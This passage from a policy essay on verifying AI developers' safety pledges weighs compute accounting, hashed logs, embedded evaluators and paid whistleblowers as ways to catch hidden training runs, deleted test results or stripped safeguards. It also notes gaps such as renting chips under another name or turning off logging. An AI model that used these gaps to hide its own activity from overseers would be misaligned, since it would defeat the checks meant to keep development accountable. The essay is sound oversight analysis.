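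A simpler version compares the total computation a developer's chips performed with the total the developer can explain. If a developer runs a million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of capacity for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁷ operations. If the developer can explain 95 percent of that, roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained. Over two months, that would be enough to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law can begin to apply.

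The accounts would have to be quite accurate to reveal a whole hidden model. They would almost certainly not reveal a modified one, because giving an existing model extra training in a dangerous skill, or removing its safeguards, may take far less than 1 percent of a month's computing. Chips rented under another company's name wouldn't appear in the register.

Unexplained chip use above a stated level could serve as a forfeiture condition, because it can be measured. But chips break, jobs crash and record-keeping fails, so a strict limit would punish some honest developers. It would be better for a large unexplained amount to trigger an inspection, with forfeiture only if the developer still couldn't account for it.

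Totals of computing use are less helpful for finding omitted results, since a test uses little computing compared with training. Detailed logs would help more. If they contained twenty batches of test questions and the company reported twelve results, an evaluator could ask about the other eight. Anthropic's policy includes a goal of "eyes on everything", under which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. The company intends this for its own oversight, but embedded evaluators could use the same logs. The company could publish a hash of the logs each day to make later edits detectable, although that wouldn't help if somebody had turned off the logging first.

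### People who know what happened

An employee who saw a manager delete a result can report it, even if no technical proof or total would reveal the deletion. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect whoever made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

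This is a good internal process, but the company decides whether to publish the results, which it "may" do after confirming a serious problem. An escrow adjudicator would need to hear from staff directly. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but not those who report to a private adjudicator. Confidentiality agreements could also deter employees from handing over test results, even if they were free to criticise the company in general terms. The pledge should therefore include the developer's written consent for any employee to give evidence to the adjudicator.

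Someone is much more likely to come forward when many people know about misconduct. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a false statement in one, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 percent. If only five people knew about a deleted test, the chance would be about 5 percent. The real figures could be lower, because colleagues have shared loyalties and many own stock that would lose value.

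Rewards can make employees more likely to report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that among frauds at large US companies, employees exposed 41 percent of cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often collect part of what the government recovers, but 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A tenth of a $500 million deposit would be a $50 million reward. If that raised each of the five employees' chances of reporting to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 41 percent.

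A large reward would also attract false or mistaken accusations, so a developer shouldn't lose its deposit on an employee's word alone. An accusation should instead entitle the panel to see particular records or send in the evaluators to establish whether it is true.

### Combining the methods

In the earlier calculation, an adjudicator had a 72 percent chance of establishing each of the five hidden facts, so it could establish all five and prove a breach only about 19 percent of the time. Suppose that embedded evaluators with full logs, backed by compute accounting and paid whistleblowers, raised the chance to 90 percent for the models that exist, 95 percent for the tests the company ran, 90 percent for omitted results, 85 percent for how staff use the model, and 80 percent for the testers' effort, which would remain harder to judge. The adjudicator would then prove a breach about 52 percent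 of the time.

Assuming a 5 percent chance of wrongful forfeiture, the deposit needed to deter a $2 billion breach would fall from $13.3 billion to about $4.2 billion, and the cost of posting it from $2 billion to about $630 million. These inputs are guesses, but they illustrate why combining methods is worthwhile. The benefit is still limited, because an adjudicator that could establish the other four facts with certainty but had only a 72 percent chance of judging effort correctly would miss more than a quarter of breaches.

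| Method | Which models exist | Which tests the company ran | How hard the testers tried | Which results it left out | How staff use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 | Partly, from company records | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly, and only at the time of the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly | Mostly | Better than any other method, but still a judgement | Mostly, if they can search the logs | Mostly |
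| Sealed hardware or zero-knowledge proof | No | Only the test in the proof | The tools and number of attempts, but not the skill | No | No |
| Compute accounting | Only those from large training runs | Rarely | No | Rarely, without detailed logs | The amount of use, but not its purpose |
| Protected whistleblowing | If enough people know | If enough people know | Sometimes | Sometimes, even if the logs are gone | If enough people know |
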